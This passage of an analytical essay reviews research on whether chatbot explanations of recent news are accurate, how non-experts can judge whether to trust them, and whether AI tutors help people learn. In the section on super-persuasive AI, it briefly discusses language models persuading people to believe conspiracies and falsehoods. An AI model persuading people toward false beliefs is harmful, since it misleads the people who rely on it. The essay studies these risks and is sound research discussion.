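Hardly any of this research compares chatbots with the sources people would otherwise use. An exception is Peters and Chin-Yee, who compared models' summaries of medical articles with expert summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalization. But most people would otherwise read a headline, and Peters and Chin-Yee cite studies showing that science reporters often exaggerate too.

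Chatbots are probably more accurate than social media. Full Fact tested them on false claims that were circulating online, and they were wrong only some of the time, while anyone who believed the posts would have been wrong every time. In its ten-week test, none of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive political questions. In the MIT study described earlier, people judged news items more accurately while a chatbot was helping them.

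News articles also go out of date. Live Science's article on HAWK did, and a chatbot that found the designers' announcement would have given a better answer. A hurried search probably has the same weakness as Luna's, since a person who skims search previews to find out who PayPal's chief executive is could find the same old page, though she would at least see that there are 17 other results.

So using a chatbot is likely to be better than believing a viral post but worse than reading an expert's summary. There is too little evidence to say whether it is better than reading a headline and perhaps a few paragraphs, as many people do.

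### A test for the first week

To get a usable error rate for AI explanations of new developments, testers have to use events less than a week old. They would choose a list of sources in advance, such as security advisories, medical journals, drug regulators, courts and company announcements, and draw 20 new items from them at random every day. This would keep them from testing only stories that had already caused confusion.

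Users would ask the ordinary consumer apps three questions about each item on the first, third and seventh days. They would ask for a fact, an explanation, and a consequence, such as whether a bank customer needs to do anything. Some users would word their questions neutrally, and others would include a common mistake. For comparison, other people would answer the same questions after reading one news report or searching for five minutes.

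The test would have to include facts that are still changing. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) tells its question writers to avoid such facts, such as the number of victims of an event. This keeps the answer key stable but excludes questions like the one about the Myanmar earthquake, which the assistants in the EBU study found hard. Experts could grade each answer twice, first against what anyone could have known that day and again a month later against what turned out to be true. For example, an answer on July 28 that HAWK was still in the contest would pass the first check but fail the second, while the same answer on July 30 would fail both.

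Graders would not know whether a chatbot or a person wrote each answer. They would record factual errors, missing conditions that would change what a reader should do, and any acknowledgment that the evidence was limited.

If about 10% of answers are wrong, the testers would need roughly 865 items to measure the error rate to within two percentage points. At 20 items a day, that would take just over six weeks. Asking four chatbots one question about each item on all three days would produce 10,380 answers. Grading each answer once, at five minutes per answer, would take 865 hours. Asking all three kinds of question would triple the grading time.

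Tests of AI explanations should report error rates separately for each kind of question and each day after a development, because an average would hide differences that matter to users. If a chatbot's explanations were wrong 25% of the time on the first day and 5% on the seventh, a reader with nothing urgent to decide would do best to ask again the following week.

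## Whether non-experts can tell when to trust an AI explanation

Until somebody publishes error rates like these, a reader who asks about an attack on the first day has to decide whether to believe the answer. She usually asks because she can't judge the subject, so she has to judge the source. Philosophers call this the novice-expert problem. The standard account is Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), in which a layperson hears two experts contradict each other and doesn't know enough to say who is right.

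### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman thought the layperson's position was difficult but not hopeless. A layperson can consider the arguments each expert gives, whether other experts agree, and the experts' credentials, interests, and track records. A chatbot user can look for the same five things, but they tend to be harder to find or less informative.

A layperson often can't follow experts' arguments, but Goldman suggested that she could watch how they argue. If one of two cryptographers answers every objection and the other keeps changing the subject, that is some evidence for the first. Goldman warned against judging by speed and polish, because a well-coached speaker can have both without knowing much. Chatbots give fast, polished answers on almost every subject. A chatbot also has no opponent unless the user asks it for the best objection to its own answer, and in that case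 the same chatbot produces both sides of the argument.

A layperson can use credentials to learn what other experts think of an expert. A model's test scores are narrower than a credential such as a medical license, because they cover only the tests and not a whole field. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* warns that users may infer general competence from success at a narrow task. It also cites a systematic review of studies claiming that AI outperformed doctors, very few of which were designed in a way that could establish this. A layperson is unlikely to notice that problem.

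The interests behind an AI explanation are easier to judge, at least roughly. Anyone can find out which company made a chatbot and consider whether that company has a stake in the answer. But users can't see how the company trained the model to treat a subject.

Goldman thought track records were the most promising way for non-experts to judge whom to trust. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still check whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. Some claims about new technology also become checkable, such as a prediction that a company will release a fix by Friday, but most people will never be able to check others, such as a claim that HAWK's grids have a symmetry. And when a company replaces its model, the track record users remember is the old model's.

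### Asking a second chatbot

The easiest way to look for agreement is to ask another chatbot. Goldman pointed out that extra believers add little evidence if they all got their belief from the same source. If a guru's followers accept whatever he says, a thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. Chatbots don't copy each other so directly, but they learn from much of the same text and may find the same web pages.

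Suppose two chatbots each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the second contradicts nine in ten of the first's mistakes, and an answer they both give is 99% likely to be right. But if both are wrong on the same 8% of questions, the second contradicts only one in five of the first's mistakes. Their agreement then raises the chance of a right answer from 90% to just 92%.

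For *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) wrote six questions about small visual details in films, which are rarely described online. Step 3.5 Flash, the model used in their experiments, got almost all of them wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash were often right on five of the questions, but all three failed to identify the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

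Six questions are far too few to measure how often models share errors. Still, asking a second chatbot would have exposed many of the mistakes, though it might have failed on the hardest question. It might also fail on the first day of a new discovery, when there is little for any chatbot to find. Disagreement between chatbots is therefore more useful than agreement, because it proves that at least one of them is wrong.

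### How often people follow wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) controlled when an AI made mistakes to test whether people noticed them. They used seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

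In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender," meaning people adopt an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny.

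The 79.8% overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Comparing scores with and without the assistant is a better guide. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the assistant got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

The assistant's wrong answers did real harm, but people still scored higher with it than without it, averaging about 51% even though it was wrong about half the time. If people behaved the same way whatever its error rate, it would have to be wrong nearly two-thirds of the time to lower their scores overall. But they were poor at picking out the wrong answers. They were also more confident than people without the assistant (77% against 65%), and getting more wrong answers from it didn't noticeably reduce their confidence.

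People judged the assistant's answers better when they earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. In the third experiment, with 450 people, the group given both rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they hadn't simply become suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

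### Whether people use a track record

People may not use an AI's track record even when they have it. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) describes an experiment in which 490 people asked a chatbot for advice on everyday problems. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to be useless to some of them. For example, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants to a participant who asked about lazy teammates.

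Everyone then read ordinary, well-written advice from the same chatbot on a moral dilemma, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to a stranger for $300. People who had first received useless advice trusted the chatbot less, but its advice on the dilemma changed their answers about as much as it changed everyone else's. This one normal answer also repaired most of the damage to the chatbot's reputation, raising these people's average rating of its quality from −33 to about 1 on a scale from −50 to 50.

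Ignoring the record could be reasonable if people judged the advice by its arguments, but another experiment, with 663 people, suggests they didn't. The chatbot's recommendation was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, although absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated, seemed to weaken it. People apparently accepted advice that looked good enough. They may pay more attention to a track record on factual questions, where they can find out who was right.

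### Giving up "I don't know"

People who can't judge an answer can decline to give one, but Marcoccia and colleagues found that people with access to AI rarely did. In one of their experiments, with 310 people, participants declined to answer 44% of questions without AI and 3% with it. In three later experiments, the share of correct answers among people with no money at stake fell from 27% without AI to 9% with it.

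The fall in accuracy doesn't show how often AI is right, because the researchers chose questions that their model would get wrong. They did this to rule out the possibility that people stopped saying "I don't know" because they had found a reliable source. But the participants didn't know how the questions had been chosen. If chatbots had usually given them good answers before, it was fairly sensible to believe a confident one about the color of a cartoon turtle. The loss of correct answers is harder to excuse, because it means some people dropped answers they would have got right alone.

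Financial incentives only slightly changed how often people with AI declined to answer. In one experiment, participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining, with a reminder of these terms beside every question. People with AI still declined only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people without it. Over six questions, that works out to an average loss of about 36 cents with AI and three cents without.

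Even when the advice appeared without people asking for it, as AI summaries do above search results, the share of questions people declined to answer when no money was at stake fell from 35% to 1%.

People can overestimate how well they did with AI's help, even when it improves their answers. WBUR (2026) describes a study in which participants answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People who used AI scored three points higher than those who didn't, but overestimated their own scores by an average of four points.

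### Whether reasons help

An AI can also give its reasons, which might help people catch its mistakes. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with an AI's answers, six of which were right. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw reasons from the model, reasons from a human expert, or the probability the model assigned to each option.

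| What people saw with the AI's answer | Followed its right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The model's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Anyone who copied the AI every time would have scored 60%. Only the group shown the model's reasons beat that, so the other three would have done better by copying the AI. Even the best group corrected no more than half of the AI's mistakes. With 20 people per group, the result needs repeating, especially since the paper gives the same test statistic for the overall scores and the corrections, probably by mistake.

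Reasons helped less with visual puzzles, where people had to find the missing picture in a grid. The AI was again right on six out of ten puzzles. People who saw its written reasons corrected only 16% of its mistakes, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. In a smaller study of 27 people, accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer and didn't improve further when they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. A 2026 study of people screening innovation proposals found that narrative reasons made them more likely to accept the AI's wrong verdicts.

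Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested reasons and links together. They gave 308 people hard factual questions, such as whether Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. The last two columns of the table are estimates that assume people would respond the same way however often Theta was right.

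| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Score if the AI is right half the time | Score if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Reasons | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Reasons and links | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

When the AI gave no reasons or links, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Reasons made people accept both right and wrong answers more often. Links alone made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

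Links to sources help people more than reasons do when the AI is wrong half the time, because there are many mistakes to catch. If it is right 90% of the time, reasons help more because they persuade people to accept answers that are usually right. Readers therefore need links most for news from the past few days, which chatbots get wrong more often.

### What separates the helpful cases from the harmful

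An AI's reasons seem to help people who can check them, but mostly reassure everyone else. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the model's reasoning with the text. A visual puzzle is harder to check because the reader first has to match the explanation's words to shapes. An innovation proposal doesn't contain the facts that would show whether the idea will work.

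Shaw and Nave's puzzles don't fit this account well. They also contain everything needed to check an answer, and the assistant explained its answers, yet people accepted four out of five wrong ones. One difference is that the assistant's wrong answer was often the one people already had in mind, so nothing prompted them to check. People rejected wrong answers twice as often when they received feedback and were rewarded for accuracy. So readers probably need both a way to check the reasons they are given and some cause for doubt in order to benefit from them.

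This is a guess based on a few experiments that differ in many other ways. To test it, researchers could show all readers the same explanations of new attacks, some wrong. They would give half the readers the original announcements, then warn half of each group that one explanation in four contained an error. If the guess is right, readers who got both the announcements and the warning would catch far more errors than readers who got only one.

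A reader may be able to check only part of an explanation. If a chatbot says that the attack on HAWK-256 reduced the work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, and so made it about 67 million times easier, she can check the arithmetic on a calculator, but she has to take the two figures on trust.

Many chatbots also display reasoning steps before they answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a model look like a mind. This makes the model seem like something a person could defer to, and people do defer to it if they believe it knows more than they do. Users may see only a smaller model's summary of the reasoning, or a label such as "evaluating."

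The paper doesn't test this argument with an experiment, and it acknowledges that visible reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference. Its advice to discourage people from asking models for reasons also conflicts with the LSAT result, where the model's reasons were the most useful help anyone received. The advice makes more sense when users can't check the reasons.

### When being convinced stops counting as evidence

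In *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026), the philosopher Ari Deller predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and argues that problems in training could plausibly leave it unreliable about the truth. If both happen, people would have less justification for any belief they form by hearing arguments.

For example, a reader might find 80% of sound arguments convincing, but only 20% of unsound ones. If half of the arguments she meets are sound, one that convinces her is 80% likely to be sound. But if AI writes the unsound arguments, and they also convince her 80% of the time, an argument that convinces her is only 50% likely to be sound, the same as before she read it.

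The non-expert is in the same position as Grundmann's observer, who knows that a red lamp is shining and so can't learn an object's color by looking. If the non-expert can't tell which arguments AI wrote, she has to doubt those that people wrote too.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,724 Americans, and their main result is the title of their paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre España says the methods that make models most persuasive also make them less accurate. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* says companies supplying persuasive AI could gain power by deciding which positions it will argue for.

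The more persuasive falsehoods people meet, the less reason they have to believe an argument that convinces them. If 95% of the arguments in the example were sound, one that convinced the reader would still be 95% likely to be sound, even though her being convinced would not be evidence of that. The threat is therefore greatest where someone has a stake in persuading people, as in politics and advertising. It is smaller when a person asks a chatbot how signatures work and nobody has told it to take a side.

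Rejecting all arguments would be a poor defense, because people would be stuck with whatever they already believed. Deller also warns that persuasive AI could intensify motivated reasoning, in which people look for support for what they want to believe. But track records and direct observation would still be evidence, since neither depends on how convincing an argument is.

People may also trust AI for reasons unrelated to its merits. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students whom they would turn to in 30 situations. The students chose an adult 35% of the time and AI 28% of the time, mostly for factual questions. Students who trusted other people less were more likely to choose AI.

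This is a correlation in a small group, so it doesn't prove that distrust of people causes trust in AI. If distrust does have that effect, people are making a mistake. A vendor's commission gives the clinic owner a reason to doubt the vendor, but she needs separate evidence that the chatbot is reliable.

### Checks a layperson can carry out

Opening a source is the best-supported way for a non-expert to check an AI explanation. Participants in Kim's experiment clicked on links only about a quarter of the time, but having links still reduced their agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points when the answer came without reasons. Forty-five of them wrote that they had overruled Theta when a source contradicted it. The links in the experiment were all real and relevant, but a chatbot's links about a new event may lead to an outdated page, so the date is worth checking too. Earlier experiments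 found that links didn't help people learn more from a summary, but a reader can discover that an answer is wrong without learning much about the subject.

Looking for contradictions takes even less time. According to one of Theta's wrong answers, more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but the figures it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make the share about half. People were less likely to accept wrong answers that contradicted themselves. But only three of the 12 wrong explanations had this flaw, so an explanation that passes the check can easily be false. Asking the same question again in a new chat may reveal more contradictions, because models often change their answers. Repeating the question neutrally is better than objecting, since a model may change a right answer when the user objects.

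The feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment suggests that keeping score would also help. A reader could note what a chatbot says about a few recent events and check its answers a week later. But even 30 questions would give only a rough estimate. If a chatbot got 27 right, its true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be from 74% to 97%.

A non-expert can ask a chatbot how certain its answer is. A study described by UC Irvine (2025) found that people generally overestimate how accurate language models are, and judge accuracy better when the wording of an answer conveys uncertainty. But the researchers inserted that wording themselves, while a user has to rely on the chatbot's own estimate of its certainty, which may be too high.

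There is only indirect evidence that it helps her to decide what she thinks before she asks the AI. In Cohen's study of 27 people, those who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's. Sticking with her own answer would protect her from some of the AI's mistakes but also preserve some of her own, so deciding first is most useful on subjects she knows something about.

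If the checks don't settle the matter, a non-expert can still say "I don't know." The clinic owner, for example, can ask the vendor to wait and to put in writing which of her systems use HAWK.

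## Whether AI can explain in ways that keep people thinking

The clinic owner can protect her money without learning how signatures work. Someone who wants to learn how they work can ask the same chatbot, but how much she learns may depend on how much of the work she has to do herself. The minutes in this table are rough guesses for a newcomer.

| What the person does | How it could help | What the HAWK reader would do | Minutes |
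|---|---|---|---|
| Reads an answer | It supplies facts and reasons she lacks | Read why her bank is safe | 1 |
| Tries first | She finds out what she doesn't know, and looks for it in the explanation | Guess whether her bank is safe, and why, before reading | 3 |
| Answers guiding questions | She makes the connections herself, in small steps | Say what a signature proves, then who suffers if someone forges one | 10 |
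| Explains it back | She practices recalling the explanation and notices the gaps | Write two sentences for a friend and have the chatbot correct them | 5 |

### Reading an answer

In Liu's experiments on fractions, the people who asked the AI for answers did worst once it was gone, but copying an answer is different from reading about something new. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) tested undergraduates who learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an analytical essay on it under supervision, with or without ordinary AI tools. The students who'd had AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test afterward, and a smaller gain remained a week later.

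Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating, since students with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test. Studying without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and AI increased that gain by roughly a quarter. For the HAWK reader, studying the subject at all probably matters more than whether a chatbot helps. Contractor and Reyes also found that AI didn't change how much students thought they knew.

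This seems to conflict with Melumad and Yun, whose participants learned less from AI summaries than from web search. The results may differ because the researchers measured different things. Contractor and Reyes found the gain on a test of facts and concepts, whereas Melumad and Yun examined what people could write in their own words. The essays by Contractor and Reyes's students, which are closer to what Melumad and Yun examined, hardly improved. Reading an AI's answer may help people learn what a signature is but do little to help them explain one.

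### Trying first

Trying a question before seeing an explanation ought to help, because a person who has got stuck knows what she needs from the explanation. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested a mild version of this idea with 334 university students preparing for an exam that rewarded good scores. One group had only the textbook, another could use an AI tutor from the start, and a third had to read alone before using the tutor.

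Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, but Fischer and colleagues found that students who had it from the start scored 0.21 higher than those who had to wait. If those two groups were equally large, they outscored the textbook group by about 0.34 and 0.13, respectively. A summary of the study, *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, suggests this was because students with free access asked short questions as they worked, while those who had waited asked them in a burst.

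Having to read alone isn't quite the same as having to attempt an answer. In an experiment on learning about wind turbines, requiring an attempt did harm. *Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (Lepennetier, Fleury and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for mechanical engineering and computer science students to learn how turbines work: reading an 18-page document, talking with AI, or talking with AI after a short task in which they explained the subject to themselves.

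Students in the explain-first group did worse than both other groups on transfer questions, which ask people to apply what they have learned to new cases. The harm was greatest among students who knew little about the subject. The researchers had hoped that explaining first would improve learning and reduce overconfidence.

This unexpected result comes from one experiment, so it needs repeating, and its cause is unclear. A newcomer who has to explain a turbine before asking the AI about it may settle on a wrong explanation and then ask only about the parts she thought of. Or she may have run out of patience. Researchers could test this by having the AI correct the first attempt before explaining anything. That should remove most of the harm if wrong ideas are the cause, but not if lost patience is.

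The HAWK reader knows nothing about lattices, so trying to explain the attack herself before reading about it would be a bad way to start. She could still guess whether her bank is in danger, which takes only a few seconds and no mathematics.

### Guiding questions

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports the best-known test of an AI that guides people without telling them the answer. Nearly 1,000 students in grades nine to 11 at a Turkish high school took part in the fall of 2023. The Hechinger Report's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* (2024) describes the procedure. Teachers reviewed a math topic with the whole class, which then practiced for 90 minutes in one of three ways, chosen at random: with ChatGPT, with a version of ChatGPT that gave hints but not answers, or with no AI. Afterwards everyone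 took a test alone. The researchers did this for four topics.

| Group | Problems solved in practice, for every 100 solved without AI | Test score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 148 | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 227 | No clear change |

The guided tutor avoided the harm, but its users' large advantage in practice had disappeared by the test. They still thought they had done significantly better than they would have without the tutor. Students with the open chatbot didn't think it had made them learn less, although it had.

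The two chatbots also differed in accuracy. The researchers had given the guided tutor the correct solutions, while the open chatbot got the problems right half of the time and used a wrong method on 42% of them. Some of the 17% may therefore come from bad explanations, which a current model would rarely give on school math. Bad explanations probably don't account for all of it, because the AI in Liu's study also had the right solutions, and people who copied from it still did worse on their own.

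Students can also score higher after a lesson with a guided AI tutor than after a class. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin built a tutor from his course materials and gave it directions on how to frame its answers, according to Harvard Gazette's *What if AI could help students learn* (2025). Each of 194 students took one lesson with it and one in class. *AI la facultate*, from the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that the median test score was 4.5 after the AI lesson and 3.5 after the class, and that the AI lesson took 49 minutes, compared with about 60 for the class. The students took the test right after each lesson, so the scores don't measure how much they remembered later.

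### Four trials in ordinary classes

Researchers reported four larger trials in 2026. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* describes a trial in schools in Sierra Leone. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo, the education nonprofit Khan Academy's AI tutor, in Tennessee. Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* describes a trial at the University of Maryland. Li, Bray and colleagues reported the largest trial in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*.

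| Trial | Students | What the AI did | How much students used it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, eight weeks | 1,763 aged 13 or older | Asked guiding questions in lessons that teachers led | About 15 hours each | Math scores up 0.26 standard deviations |
| Tennessee, two years | Low scorers in 18 middle schools | Coached without giving answers, if students clicked on it | Typically on a third of the days they practiced | Up 0.06 to 0.08 a year |
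| Maryland, one semester | 2,379 undergraduates | Answered questions from course materials | 15% ever opened it | Grades 4.1 points lower out of 100, comparing students on the same courses |
| 19 universities, three semesters | 7,200 | Whatever each instructor designed | Unevenly | Supervised exam scores up 0.32 |

These results differ partly because the studies differed in who made sure students did the thinking. In Sierra Leone, the teacher introduced the lesson, students worked through it with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Guiding questions made up 76% of Gemini's messages and direct solutions 2%. Students were mainly trying to get an answer in only 5% of conversations. The comparison classes had ordinary lessons, so working in pairs and the class discussion may have helped as much as the AI.

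Students in Tennessee could reach an AI tutor with one click, but they messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Their gains were about what would be expected, based on earlier research, from Khan Academy's exercises without AI. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but most students don't use it that way.

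In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested whether requiring students to use the tutor would help, in a study of more than 6,000 middle-school students in the same district. Help after a mistake made students more likely to get the next question right, but the gains on a short test a week later were small and uncertain.

The students who used the assistant in the Maryland trial probably don't account for the whole fall in grades. Suppose 15% of the students in the same-course comparison opened it, as in the whole trial. To produce the entire 4.12-point fall, they would each have had to lose about 28 points on average (4.12/0.146), which is hard to believe. The university's provost suggests that offering the assistant signaled that AI was acceptable, so students turned to other chatbots. The fall could also be due to chance, because the researchers randomized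 only 30 instructors, and the fall across all courses was 2.9 points and not statistically significant. The trial is decent evidence against handing out a chatbot with no plan for its use, but it doesn't reliably show how using one affects a student.

Li and colleagues have the most encouraging result, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59. Most instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. The result supports having students try first, but the instructors also built role-plays, simulations and practice exams, and the trial can't separate the effects of each. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' freedom to design their own tools, but this is a guess because no group in the trial used a standard tool. Teachers in Sierra Leone also got good results by planning lessons around a ready-made tool.

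These designs may also not benefit everyone equally. In Sierra Leone, the effect grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation of prior skill, so a student one standard deviation above average would have gained about 0.45, and a student one standard deviation below only about 0.06. Together with the wind-turbine result, this suggests that designs that make people work suit those who already know something about the subject, which most adults don't when it is a new attack or drug.

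### Explaining it back

Explaining a topic after reading about it avoids the problem in the wind-turbine experiment, because by then the person has something correct to explain. Being able to explain is also one of the abilities in Hills's account of understanding. The chatbot users in Aslanov and Felmer's study realized how little they had understood once they had to write it down. A chatbot could also tell them which part was wrong.

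None of the trials above tested this separately, so the case for it is mostly inference. People also rarely ask for it. Only 0.7% of the requests to Maryland's assistant were for feedback on work students had already done, according to Playtech, while 74% were for answers, explanations or solutions. A sensible experiment for the HAWK reader would be to follow the answer with one request ("How would you explain this to a friend?") and test her on a different attack a month later.

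### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic publishes *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and uses it in training them. The document accepts that people will depend on AI for information they can't check, as they depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia. It adds that the source has to be reliable and that people's trust has to respond to how reliable it is. These requirements are close to the first two conditions for deference. The document counts complacency and dependence without those safeguards as ways AI can damage human thinking.

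Under the same document's test for individual cases, reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection." Someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but that changes if they have said they want to improve. Claude should also encourage independent thinking, partly because it talks to so many people that pushing them all towards its own views could affect a whole society.

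This is hard to apply to a one-line message. A model can't tell from "Is my bank at risk?" whether the person would like to understand signatures, and it usually has no other information about her. It also can't help her match her trust to its reliability if nobody has measured how reliable it is on last week's news.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that much of the spec consists of defaults, the model's best guess at what people want, which users and developers can override. A school can therefore set up a tutor that holds back answers, and an adult can ask for one too. OpenAI also commits to optimizing responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site."

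Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended. OpenAI has released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as much of its Model Spec as possible, with a few examples for each part. Such tests can show whether a reply follows the rules, but not whether the reader could explain the subject afterwards.

Getting a model to teach can be hard even for someone who knows exactly what they want it to do. One instructor in Li's trial rewrote the instructions several times, but the AI kept answering the discussion questions for students. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) reports that a change to the instructions made Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, give away the final answer about 85% less often. But students then put in less thought, apparently because more of them just kept asking for the answer.

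### Whether withholding an answer is paternalistic

Suppose the HAWK reader asks whether her bank is at risk, and the chatbot responds with a question about what she thinks a digital signature is for. She may be worried or standing in a queue, and she didn't ask for a lesson. Most people would be irritated if even a friend withheld an answer this way.

Anthropic calls paternalism and moralizing disrespectful, and says an unhelpful answer is never automatically the safe one. In an example from OpenAI, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and a model that first raises ethical questions about the venture violates the Model Spec. Asking the HAWK reader to think about signatures before she can hear about her bank is a milder form of paternalism, since it puts someone else's idea of what she needs ahead of what she asked for.

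Guiding questions would also take a lot of her time. If they add nine minutes to each answer and she asks 300 questions a year, they add 45 hours. Hardwig argues that people have to choose where to be intellectually independent, and a chatbot that quizzed her about everything would make that choice for her.

A defender of guiding questions can reply that people don't always want what they ask for in the moment. The chess learners, for example, knowingly overused AI help. Given the choice beforehand, some would have chosen a coach that refused to help too soon. For them, refusing help in the middle of a game would respect what they wanted on reflection better than giving it.

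I would not stretch that to strangers, because a chatbot can't see anybody's considered wishes.

It can only guess at them, and if it guesses wrong, it gives a lesson to someone who needed a fact. People can get around this by deciding in advance. The HAWK reader could tell her chatbot to make her try first when she asks about security, and to answer everything else directly. This isn't paternalism, because she set the rule herself, and both companies' documents allow it. But she can cancel the rule with one message whenever she feels impatient.

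Teachers have a better case for withholding answers, because their students are there to learn and will be tested whether or not they enjoyed the practice. The case is weakest in an emergency, such as when a patient reacts badly to a drug.

The evidence strengthens the objection. Someone who overrides another person's request should be fairly sure that doing so will help her, and the experiments on making people wait or explain first suggest otherwise for newcomers. But someone who answers with a bare "no" also decides for her that she has no use for the reason. Giving the answer first and the reason immediately after avoids both problems.

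### The pull towards quick answers

Companies have commercial reasons to answer quickly. A user who gets a question instead of an answer can open a rival's chatbot in seconds, as Maryland's students could. Khan Academy found that students and teachers put up with some delay from Khanmigo, knowing that it did extra checking, but still thought it was too slow. But the change that made Khanmigo give away fewer answers also made it faster, so speed and teaching don't always conflict.

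Users don't often ask for the harder kind of help. When 1,414 students in Li's trial said what they valued most about the AI, 49% mentioned practice and exam preparation, and 2% mentioned support for critical thinking. But the trial found no clear change in how students rated their courses, so making them work didn't obviously put them off. Those students had an exam to pass, though, and a company has less reason to expect the same patience from someone reading the news.

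Companies also have a commercial incentive to prolong conversations. A chatbot that ends every answer with a question may help people learn, or it may just keep them on the site. OpenAI's promise about time-on-site depends on what counts as beneficial, which the company decides for itself. An outside tester could check by randomly assigning some people to stop after the first answer and letting the rest continue. If those who continued could explain the subject no better than those who stopped, the extra questions mainly served the company.

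### Two answers for the HAWK reader

Here is an answer to "Is my bank at risk?" that only informs:

> No. HAWK was never in use, so this attack doesn't affect your bank.

And here is one that also equips her for the next headline:

> No, because no bank signed with HAWK. It was only a candidate in a US standards contest, and its designers withdrew it on July 29, 2026. If your bank used the broken scheme, the answer could be yes, because someone who breaks a signature scheme can impersonate whoever signs with it. So when you see another headline like this, you can check which scheme it concerns and who signs with it. If you'd like to practice, what would you want to know if somebody broke ML-DSA, which some banks are testing?

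The longer answer has 76 more words, which take about 20 seconds to read. At 300 questions a year, that adds up to 100 minutes, compared with 45 hours for guiding questions. The longer answer withholds nothing, and she can stop after the first word. If she reads on, she gets a reason she can reuse, a fact that would change the conclusion, and a date to check. The question at the end is optional, so most people will probably ignore it, as most students in Tennessee ignored their tutor.

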